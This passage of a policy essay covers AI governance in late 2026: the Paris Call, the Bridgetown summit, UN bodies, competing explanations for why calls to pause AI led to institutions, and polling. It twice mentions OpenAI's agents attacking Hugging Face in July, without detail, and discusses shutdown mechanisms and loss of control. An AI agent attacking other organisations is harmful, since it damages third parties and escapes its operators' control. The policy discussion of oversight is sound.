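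On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal AI policy and keep America in the lead. It is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027. According to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), at its first meeting the force commissioned an assessment of the risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models, and ordered work on a system for reporting incidents. Such a system would help the government notice if companies were losing control of their models, regardless of Trump's view on slowing AI development.

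### The Paris Call

The French hosts of the Paris summit in February 2025 had played down "exaggerated anxieties" about AI. On 9 November 2026, after a meeting at the Élysée Palace, Emmanuel Macron said the technology posed "real risks to our collective security". The meeting ended with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries that signed that day: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, Cohere and Hugging Face. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion, but the United States did not sign, nor did China, Google or Meta. Some reports mention seven companies or around 50 participants, figures that describe the meeting rather than the signatories. Macron said on 23 November that 18 heads of state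 and government and 11 AI leaders had signed.

ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) gives a detailed account of the commitments, based on a statement from the French presidency:

- **Evaluation.** Governments, developers and researchers will build a common framework for testing models, using the existing network of safety institutes. The tests will cover cyberattacks, nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. The results will go into a public repository unless they are sensitive.
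- **Incidents.** The signatories will improve early warnings and reports of serious incidents, and study a dedicated international mechanism. Governments plan secure channels for whistleblowers.
- **Responsibility.** Developers will disclose their models' known risks, let qualified outsiders evaluate them, strengthen internal oversight and set up ways to interrupt a model's operation. Governments will clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.

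A shutdown mechanism stops a model that is already running. It would have been useful in July, when OpenAI's agents were attacking Hugging Face, but it doesn't prevent a company from training a stronger model, as pause advocates want. The companies did not agree on a common level of risk at which they would have to use the mechanism, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the call lacked means of enforcement. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) noted that the French presidency's statement has neither a timetable nor penalties.

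The French presidency claimed that the call was the first declaration to bring together company commitments to a coordinated international response. That overstates how new the call was, because sixteen companies had already made joint promises at Seoul, including a conditional halt, which the Paris Call apparently lacks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere signed both, so the Paris Call added duties for them to disclose and report but did not tighten their promise to stop.

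The public repository may be more valuable than the switch. The British institute keeps many of its results private, and anyone arguing for or against a pause has to rely on what companies choose to publish. Unfortunately, the exception for sensitive results will probably cover the most alarming ones, because a detailed account of how a model helps build a weapon is itself dangerous.

Macron told the newspaper Les Echos that France was creating "the start" of regulation for frontier AI, according to Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026). He said the idea was to build a framework that takes the dangers into account without refusing innovations. The same article describes a charter on protecting children from AI, separate from the Paris Call and planned for the following day. Two weeks later Macron went further and argued that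 companies should have to agree to the Paris Call's principles before entering a market. This would put the most pressure on Google and Meta, but it would require legislation, and in France's case probably European legislation.

Britain and Japan took part but were not among the first six signatories. Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese prime minister, stressed that countries could oversee models in different ways. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, offered the AI Security Institute's expertise and said he would put AI at the forefront of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

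### The Bridgetown summit and its framework

António Guterres and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, hosted the last of the autumn's meetings on 23 November. The UN had expected about 150 participants, in person and online, and Berliner Zeitung put the number at more than 250. The hosts issued their own text, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, rather than asking governments to negotiate one.

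Guterres asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risk "within the next year", backed by "independent and credible oversight", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. By his account, and that of his technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, it would contain:

- shared safety measures and standards;
- comparable tests and common terms, so that one country can make sense of another's results;
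- basic transparency, including reports of serious incidents and near misses;
- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models;
- support for countries that cannot yet do these things themselves.

In an interview with Goldberg in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, Gill also raised the risks that would still remain. Countries might insure against them, or assume some damage will happen and prepare for it.

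Gill explained that the framework is not uniform regulation because countries will make different choices, and that international cooperation should make their national approaches stronger and more compatible "without imposing a single model". Many countries have no regime to harmonise yet. He cited World Bank figures that put the number of computer security incident response teams at 500 in high-income countries and six in low-income countries. Most members could not comply with a treaty that required them all to evaluate frontier models. States can also adopt a framework without ratifying anything, a political advantage that Gill did not mention.

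That makes the one-year target more realistic than it looks. States could probably agree on terms and principles by November 2027, since doing so is much quicker than passing a law like the EU's AI Act. Credible oversight would be harder, because somebody would have to pay for it, choose the overseers and persuade companies or their home governments to let them in. Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing, although the UN had said that a senior American diplomat would attend and that it expected Chinese experts.

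Guterres came close to asking for a slowdown. He said that the evolution of AI models "cannot go faster than the capacity to control their safety", according to the UN News Service's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* (2026). Taken literally, this would require developers to wait whenever safety work fell behind, roughly as Amodei had proposed in September. But Guterres also said that his aim was "not to stop innovation", and none of the listed elements would let anyone enforce the principle. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, agreed by video that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety", but argued that its spread needed to speed up, especially in poorer countries. Smith's two remarks are compatible if he meant wider use of existing models, which does not require faster work at the frontier.

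### What small states asked for

Mottley complained that small states often have no say in the rules that affect them. Asked about an AI agent that breaks into a Barbadian bank, she agreed that the frontier company behind it should pay. She also agreed that Barbados should have a "kill switch", a way of blocking a company's models during an emergency, and said that this had to be "a condition of the sale".

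Her switch would protect Barbados from a model that its own banks or hospitals depended on. It would not stop an agent running in another country from attacking them, so the demand for compensation matters more in the case of the hacked bank. It is also the demand that could affect frontier development, because a company that had to pay for its agents' break-ins anywhere in the world would be less likely to test them carelessly. But to collect, Barbados would need a court that the company obeys, and the Paris signatories had promised only to clarify liability.

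Participants also wanted access to AI. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported a proposal for countries in a region to share pools of chips, so that each would have a basic level of computing power. The Bridgetown Call urges governments, businesses and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Guterres has proposed a fund for this with an initial target of about $3 billion, but according to Berliner Zeitung, the closing text names no donors.

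These requests continue the agenda of the New Delhi summit, but in Bridgetown they were linked to safety. Gill argued that risks arise wherever people deploy AI without safeguards or an understanding of local conditions, not only in a few American and Chinese laboratories. For example, models perform worse and can be less safe in many African languages and Caribbean creoles, so a test in English may miss the problem. The ability to test models locally would help address this, unlike a pause at the frontier.

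### From the Global Dialogue to Bridgetown

The UN had prepared for this with two new bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence about the technology, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives every member state a place to discuss it. The first Dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026. Guterres said afterwards that 111 of the countries there had never taken part in a discussion on AI.

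In opening the meeting, Guterres called AI an experiment on societies "without a plan and without consent" (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety*). Johnson reports in *From AI to ‘killer robots’* that he wanted worldwide controls and said any future agreement should put safety first, especially children's safety.

The scientific panel published its first thematic brief on 21 September, the same day as the Norwegian-Finnish call. Guterres welcomed the brief and the call, and invited experts from frontier companies and safety institutes to work with the panel, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). In his speech to the General Assembly that month, he referred to the kind of risk framework he would later propose in Bridgetown. By Gill's count, 135 countries mentioned AI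 in their speeches, compared with about 50 a year earlier and three in 2017. The day before the Bridgetown summit, the panel released another brief on building capacity and testing models in local languages.

Each part of this arrangement provides something the earlier summits lacked. The panel has a forum for its findings, whereas hosts of the AI summits could leave Bengio's report out of their declarations. The Dialogue continues regardless of who hosts it. But WAM (2026) reported that Guterres warned in Bridgetown against a "race to the bottom" on safety. The companies in that race answer mainly to two governments, neither of which has backed either open call. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to keep up the pressure.

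### What happens next

The framework has three obvious opportunities in 2027. The second Global Dialogue meets in New York in May, Switzerland hosts the next AI summit in June, and the G20 leaders meet in Manchester in December. The first two fall within Guterres's year, and the third comes just after it.

In the United States the accord will remain voluntary unless Congress or an agency turns it into rules. The politics became somewhat more favourable to binding rules during the autumn. Leading the Future, a campaign fund that started with more than $100 million to discourage AI regulation, reported no new donations in the quarter before the November elections, while funds that favour AI safety had become major spenders, according to Hashim and Irwin. These donations and spending are weak evidence of what legislators will do. On 30 November, two months after signing the accord, Amodei was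 still asking Congress for binding rules.

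## Why calls for a pause led to institutions: the explanations compared

Governments responded to the alarms of 2023 and 2026 in much the same way. They held meetings, arranged model testing and collected promises from companies, but they left the pace of training to the developers.

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon drew on interviews about American health and transport policy to explain why governments take up some proposals and ignore others. He argued that problems, proposals and politics develop largely separately. Officials come to see some condition as a problem, often after a crisis. Specialists work out proposals, sometimes years before anyone wants them. Politics changes with elections, the public mood or pressure from organised groups. A proposal gets its chance when it can be matched to a recognised problem at a politically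 favourable moment. That moment is usually short, and the match is usually made with the help of somebody who has been waiting for the opportunity. Proposals last until then if they look feasible, fit decision-makers' values, and seem likely to be affordable and acceptable to the public.

In 2023 the problem was obvious, because ChatGPT had about 100 million monthly users and famous scientists were warning about where the technology might lead. A summit was a ready proposal. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman 2025), a history of British AI policy, traces the idea to 2018, when a House of Lords committee suggested holding a global summit in London by the end of 2019. Rishi Sunak provided the political opening. He had become prime minister a few weeks before ChatGPT came out, had good connections in Silicon Valley and had a weak economy to revive. A pause responded to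 the same problem, but the open letter calling for one did not specify who would check on the companies, and no senior politician had aims that a pause would serve.

By 2026 the problem was more concrete, because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. The proposals were also much better developed, and included a draft treaty, inspection methods and compulsory waits between models. But there was no political opening in Washington, where Trump accepted auditors but refused to slow down. That may have begun to change in November, when Democrats won control of Congress (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). On Kingdon's account, the new Congress is more likely to take up something already drafted and widely supported, such as compulsory testing, than a halt.

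Kingdon's account is easy to fit to events afterwards, since one can find a problem, a proposal and an opening behind almost any policy that succeeded. It also does not explain why politicians found a pause much less acceptable than an institute. Each of the six common explanations implies that certain things should have happened, and those things either did or did not happen.

### No one could enforce or verify a pause

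If the difficulty of checking compliance was the obstacle to a pause, governments should have preferred measures they could check, and moved towards limits on training as checking became easier. The lack of an international halt fits this explanation well. Governments did not monitor data centres in 2023, and most methods of inspecting them still needed years of research in late 2024.

Difficulty of enforcement explains the lack of a pause within any one country much less well than the lack of an international one. A regulator can visit a domestic data centre, and developers cannot easily get the chips elsewhere. Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that many steps in the AI supply chain involve only one to three companies worldwide, whereas each dual-use good that nuclear suppliers control has between six and 59 manufacturers. The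 United States had been restricting exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, which meant policing buyers abroad. Biden's executive order then required developers to report very large training runs, but no limit on those runs followed.

Governments also accepted promises that they could not check. Nobody could confirm that companies were protecting their model weights as they had pledged at the White House, or that they would halt under the conditions they had accepted at Seoul. If governments had insisted on verification, they would have rejected these pledges too. The difficulty of verification is a good explanation for why there was no treaty, but it does not explain well why no country set its own limit.

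### Governments knew too little to regulate

Sunak gave this reason in his speech before the Bletchley summit, and his government's white paper of March 2023 had already called it "premature to take specific regulatory action" on foundation models. If ignorance was the obstacle, we would expect governments to have learned first and regulated afterwards.

For a while Britain seemed to be moving toward a law on advanced AI. In February 2024 the government wrote that it expected all jurisdictions to want mandatory measures for the most capable systems "in time". Labour won the election that July on a manifesto that promised binding regulation for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". But in 2026, after its institute had been testing models for more than two years, Britain still had no such law.

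The EU is a difficult case for this explanation because it legislated early. There is no sign that European officials understood frontier models better than British officials did in 2023. Yet Ritchie and colleagues record that the European Parliament added general-purpose systems to its version of the AI Act in June of that year. The act passed in March 2024. Its drafters worked around their ignorance by using the amount of computation as a rough proxy, attaching extra duties to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Lack of knowledge may account for Britain's caution in 2023, but something else was delaying the law by 2026.

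### Companies lobbied for softer measures

The leading companies had access to decision-makers. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI met Sunak in May 2023 and argued that Britain could lead an international summit. Sunak announced one the next month. The White House also consulted company heads in May and announced their pledges in July. Rost writes that such commitments are voluntary "because labs designed them that way".

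If lobbying explains the outcome, rules should have become weaker after companies objected to them. California is the clearest example. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have required developers to have outsiders assess a model's safety and to have a way of shutting it down. Seth and Sankarapu point out that SB 53, the law California passed instead, has neither requirement, and that industry welcomed its flexibility.

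The companies' access does not prove that they had influence, though. Twelve members of the European Parliament had asked for a summit in April 2023, and the Lords committee had suggested one five years earlier, so Sunak might have held one anyway. The companies also did not get some of the stricter rules they requested. Sam Altman suggested licences to the Senate in May 2023, and Dario Amodei asked for binding rules in 2026, but both times the White House settled for voluntary promises. Executives may have asked in public for rules they did not expect to get while their lobbyists asked for less in private, and Altman's threat to leave Europe over the AI Act gives this view some support. Settling the question would require records of the private meetings, or drafts of the pledges and bills from before and after the companies saw them.

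Campaign spending is easier to trace, and it shows that the industry was divided. Public First, a campaign group that Anthropic and Amodei helped to fund, spent more than $63 million on the 2026 elections to promote stricter rules, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). Its rival, Leading the Future, spent at least $54 million to promote lighter rules. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had given Leading the Future $25 million, but dropped his plan to give another $25 million after his employees protested.

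The side that wanted more regulation therefore spent more, but it had the harder task. A federal law has to pass both houses and avoid a presidential veto, and Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out that AI regulation would need 60 votes in the Senate. Part of an industry can sometimes block a law that the rest of it wants. Lobbying thus explains the lack of binding laws better than it explains the creation of the institutes.

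### Rivalry with China

Trump has argued against slowing down because China might gain an advantage. If rivalry explains why calls for a pause led to institutions, the United States and China would refuse limits, countries outside the race would be freer to accept them, and measures that cause little delay would pass easily. American conduct largely fits these predictions, as does the dialogue that Washington and Beijing agreed to in September 2026, which sets no limit on training.

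Rivalry explains the choices of Britain and the EU less well, because neither ordered a pause even though neither had a lead in frontier AI to lose. A pause there might have seemed pointless, since most of the leading developers were American. Rivalry is also a weak reason for the United States to make testing voluntary, because a compulsory test need not take longer than a voluntary one. And it is a better argument against a long pause than against a short one.

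The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, so their rivalry did not prevent all cooperation. Rivalry can even provide an argument for slowing down. Stricter export controls might lengthen the American lead and give American developers more time to pause without being overtaken, though the companies or the government would still have to decide to use that time. Amodei supports three bills that would tighten the controls. The Business Times reported that in late November lawmakers were negotiating to add them to a defence bill that had to pass by the end of the year.

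### Host governments wanted standing and investment

In June 2023 Sunak said he wanted Britain to be "the geographical home of global AI safety regulation". The country's official forecaster warned that year of weak productivity growth and stagnant business investment. Hosting a summit and an institute could raise Britain's standing without driving away AI companies, while a pause would have hurt the government's hopes for growth.

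If this explanation is right, each host should have chosen a theme that suited its own interests, and they largely did. France used its summit to attract investment, and India made access to AI the main theme of its summit. An obstacle that all governments shared, such as the difficulty of verification, would not have produced these differences.

Peter Kyle's career provides further evidence. In opposition, he called Sunak an "inaction man" for refusing to hurry and demanded binding rules. As technology secretary, he said he was dealing with companies that outspent the whole British state on innovation, and that the government should act "with a bit of sense of humility". He probably knew at least as much about the risks in office as he had in opposition. Ritchie and colleagues suggest, cautiously, that the government delayed its law partly because it feared losing investment, especially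 from the United States.

The wish to attract investment explains the White House pledges less well. The United States already had most of the leading developers and did not need a summit to attract them. The call by Norway and Finland in September 2026 also has no obvious investment motive.

### Pause advocates had themselves proposed institutions

Governments may have adopted the advocates' proposals that they liked. In its April 2023 brief, the Future of Life Institute asked for audits, national agencies and research money whether or not anyone paused. Ian Hogarth, who had signed the letter calling for a pause, was running the British taskforce by the summer. The Conservative MP Damian Collins cited the letter in Parliament to argue for regulation that would require companies to show that their systems were safe.

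If this explanation is right, what governments set up should resemble what the advocates had proposed. It does, but mostly in form. The institute wanted auditors who could block a release by withholding a certificate, but Britain created a testing body with no power to block one. Some of the measures, including the summit and the AI Act, also originated before the letter.

The advocates' willingness to accept institutions probably made it easier for governments to refuse a pause, because they could do something else the advocates had asked for. That willingness does not explain why the institutions had so little power. The explanation is weaker still for 2026, when campaigners who wanted a prohibition or a moratorium got audits and incident reports instead.

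### What the differences between cases can show

No government adopted a pause, and all six explanations are consistent with that, so comparing countries cannot show which obstacle mattered most. Comparison is more useful for binding laws, which only some governments passed.

In 2023 Britain and the EU both dealt with the same companies, competition from China and similar uncertainty, but only the EU legislated. It already had a bill in progress, which Kingdon's account suggests would matter, and a market that developers would be reluctant to leave. Britain had neither, and since Brexit its governments had promoted light regulation as a way to attract business. The comparison suggests that the EU's existing bill and Britain's wish for investment help explain the difference, although there are only two cases and they differ in other ways.

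Several causes may also have worked together. Seth and Sankarapu describe three pressures that favour tests of a model's behaviour over deeper checks: companies want to release products quickly, states want to compete, and the tests are convenient. In their account, once a government accepts such tests as evidence, those drafting the next rules tend to accept them too. They do not claim to have proved this cycle. But if they are right, removing one pressure, for example through an agreement with China, would not be enough to change the outcome.

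### Public opinion and the elections of November 2026

Most Americans polled in 2023 supported pausing or slowing AI development, so voters were not the obstacle. On 3 April YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, and 69% supported it. The question first told them that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause, and did not mention anyone who disagreed. Without this introduction, support was 58%. In another YouGov poll that year, for the think tank Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, 72% of voters preferred to slow AI down, according to The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI*.

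Pollsters got similar answers in 2026. A poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC found that most Americans thought AI was developing too fast (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). A survey of 2,051 adults for CBS News found that people wanted to slow AI down but very few wanted to stop it completely (*Will AI harm humans?*, 2026).

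| Date | Pollster | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | YouGov | 69% support a six-month pause, 13% oppose it, 18% are unsure |
| 2023 | YouGov for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute | 72% prefer slowing AI down; 82% do not trust technology executives to regulate themselves |
| September 2026 | YouGov for CBS News | Most would slow AI down, but most also want the United States to develop it faster than China |
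| October 2026 | AP-NORC | 64% say AI is developing too fast, 27% say the speed is about right, 8% say too slowly |
| November 2026 | NBC exit poll | Two-thirds of voters say AI will do society more harm than good |

The poll questions differ too much to show whether opinion changed. But large majorities already wanted a slower pace in 2023, and governments did nothing about it. Politicians can safely ignore a widely held view if few people base their vote on it.

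The September answers also show that the public wants both to slow down and to beat China. The United States can do both only if its lead is large enough or China slows down too, so Trump can cite the public's wish to beat China and Amodei can cite its wish to slow down.

By November 2026 AI had become an election issue, though mostly because of data centres. They were a major factor for more than half of voters but not the most important issue, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Large majorities, including most Republicans, did not want one in their own community. Earlier CBS News polling had found that people worried about the effects on the environment and resources. These are good reasons to oppose a data centre nearby, but they do not amount to support for a pause in AI training.

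Even so, some voters approved moratoriums on building data centres. NDTV Profit counted 43 cities that voted for restrictions. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) is more sceptical about the results' national significance. It notes that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, and that the measures ranged from bans to zoning rules and approval requirements. A few dozen local restrictions will not hold back frontier training if companies can build elsewhere. But a long halt would probably need limits on data centres, and the elections showed that such limits can be popular.

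Leading the Future's success rate reveals little about what voters wanted, because the group supported many candidates in safe seats who had little record on AI. Its candidates won 41 of 48 races, with two still undecided when NDTV Profit published its count, while Public First's won 10 of 17. Leading the Future's best-known victory came in June, when Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law, lost a Democratic primary. It had put $8 million towards defeating him, and Public First had spent $15 million supporting him.

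Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that by late October the AI industry's campaign groups were changing their tactics in response to hostility from both parties. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, add that both networks largely stopped supporting candidates directly in most general elections. Leading the Future's network did support Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. Her defeat was part of a wider Democratic victory, and nobody has shown how much AI contributed to it.

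Few of the winners' promises concern the pace of development. Representative Greg Casar wants the new House majority to protect jobs, freedom and lives from "AI billionaires". Senator Ed Markey promises subpoenas, and Representative Valerie Foushee wants rules for chatbots and federal transparency standards. Scott Wiener, the architect of California's AI law, will join them in Congress. Although Trump can still veto safety legislation, The Business Times judged that the election results and growing public concern had made it more likely.

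### Four descriptions of what happened

People who agree on these events still describe them very differently. Some call the institutions a necessary first step. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that "the first steps have already been taken" towards an international regime, and set out how existing duties could grow:

- A developer that has to tell the government about a large training run might later have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually to get approval.
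- A company that has to report its data centres might later have to let inspectors in.
- A company that shares its test results might later need a regulator's permission to release the model.

Belfield expected the existing structures to create pressure to close loopholes. Four months later Trump revoked the order that contained the American duties. Belfield had allowed years or decades for the whole process, so one reversal does not refute the argument, but it shows that the first steps can be undone. Belfield also assumed that progress would continue to depend heavily on increasing computing power, and admitted that the proposals would be much less useful if it did not. By 2026 more of the progress was coming from other sources.

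Others see the institutions as a substitute for a pause, one that let development continue. Anthony Aguirre concluded in *The Pause Letter* that safety would "have to be imposed from the outside". Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, had made a similar complaint about the British white paper in 2023, saying it amounted to "toothless exhortation" and a failure to regulate AI development. Both were right that the measures did not limit training. But calling the measures a substitute implies that governments would otherwise have done something stronger, and there was little sign of that in 2023.

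A more favourable view is that the later measures corrected an unworkable demand. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic stated this most directly in the title of his 2023 essay, *RSPs are pauses done right*, and Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing down had made "little sense back then". Hubinger reasonably criticised the letter as vague, but the alternative he defended was also weakened in February 2026, when Anthropic withdrew most of its promise to halt.

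The last group thinks the whole debate was about the wrong harms. DAIR said so in its statement on the letter, and *AI Safety: Necessary, but insufficient and possibly problematic* (2024) extended the criticism to the institutions. Its author, Deepak P., a computer scientist at Queen's University Belfast, objects that governments and corporations have taken over the subject, leaving little role for researchers who had worked on fairness and accountability for years. He gives the example of a model that rejects a job applicant for reasons that correlate with race or gender. Because the model has not malfunctioned or been hacked, it may pass as safe. The applicant has to prove discrimination, but cannot do so without an explanation of the decision. He fears that safety will become "a veneer" for such systems.

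His example shows a real gap, and Britain's decision in 2025 to drop bias from its institute's work supports his concern. His claim that the safety debate weakened the AI Act is less convincing, because it depends largely on a change of wording between the 2021 draft and a December 2023 press release, and the act kept its rules on high-risk uses. Pausing frontier development would not help the applicant, since existing models can already do this kind of harm.

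These descriptions differ partly because the people who hold them have different values, and evidence can't settle that disagreement. The descriptions also imply different predictions, which people can check against what happens next.

| Description | What would support it | The record by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A necessary first step | Duties to report turn into powers to refuse | The European Commission gained enforcement powers; the United States dropped its reporting duty; the British institute still had no power to stop a release |
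| A substitute | Documents show that officials dropped a planned limit because an institute existed | No such document has come to light; Britain promised a binding law and then delayed it |
| A correction | Companies or governments halt work when a threshold they set in advance is crossed | Anthropic loosened its promise; the main halts of 2026 followed incidents or executives' own decisions |
| The wrong harms | Work on extreme risks takes staff, money or legal protection away from present harms | The British institute dropped bias; the AI Act kept its rules on high-risk uses |

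Internal government papers would help most with the second of these. If British or American officials considered and rejected a limit on training in 2023, their reasons would also help decide between the six explanations.

### Whether "shift" is the right word

No government had adopted a pause as policy in 2023, so it is misleading to say that governments shifted from a pause to institutions. Britain and the United States were both doing more about frontier AI by the end of that year than they had planned or done at the start. Britain began the year with a plan to leave AI to its existing regulators and ended it with a body that tested frontier models. The United States went from asking company heads for advice to requiring reports on large training runs.

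Regulation continued elsewhere. Seth and Sankarapu count at least 13 jurisdictions that adopted or strengthened a total of 17 laws, guidelines or similar instruments on AI between 2019 and early 2026. Some are voluntary, but the count is hard to reconcile with a general retreat from regulation.

The word is more accurate for the campaigners. Within six months of the letter, Aguirre was placing his hopes in the British summit and Hogarth was hiring testers for the government. It also fits the summits, whose hosts shifted their focus from catastrophic risk to growth and access. And it fits Anthropic, which gave up most of a promise it had actually made.

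The letter helped to make fears about advanced AI respectable, as Axios observed six months later. Axios also said that the organisers had failed to get a pause but might be making progress towards slowing AI down in the longer term. But the letter did not produce the summit or the taskforce by itself, since Sunak's government had other advice and its own reasons for wanting both. It is more accurate to say that governments in 2023 chose institutions while a pause was under discussion than that they shifted away from one.
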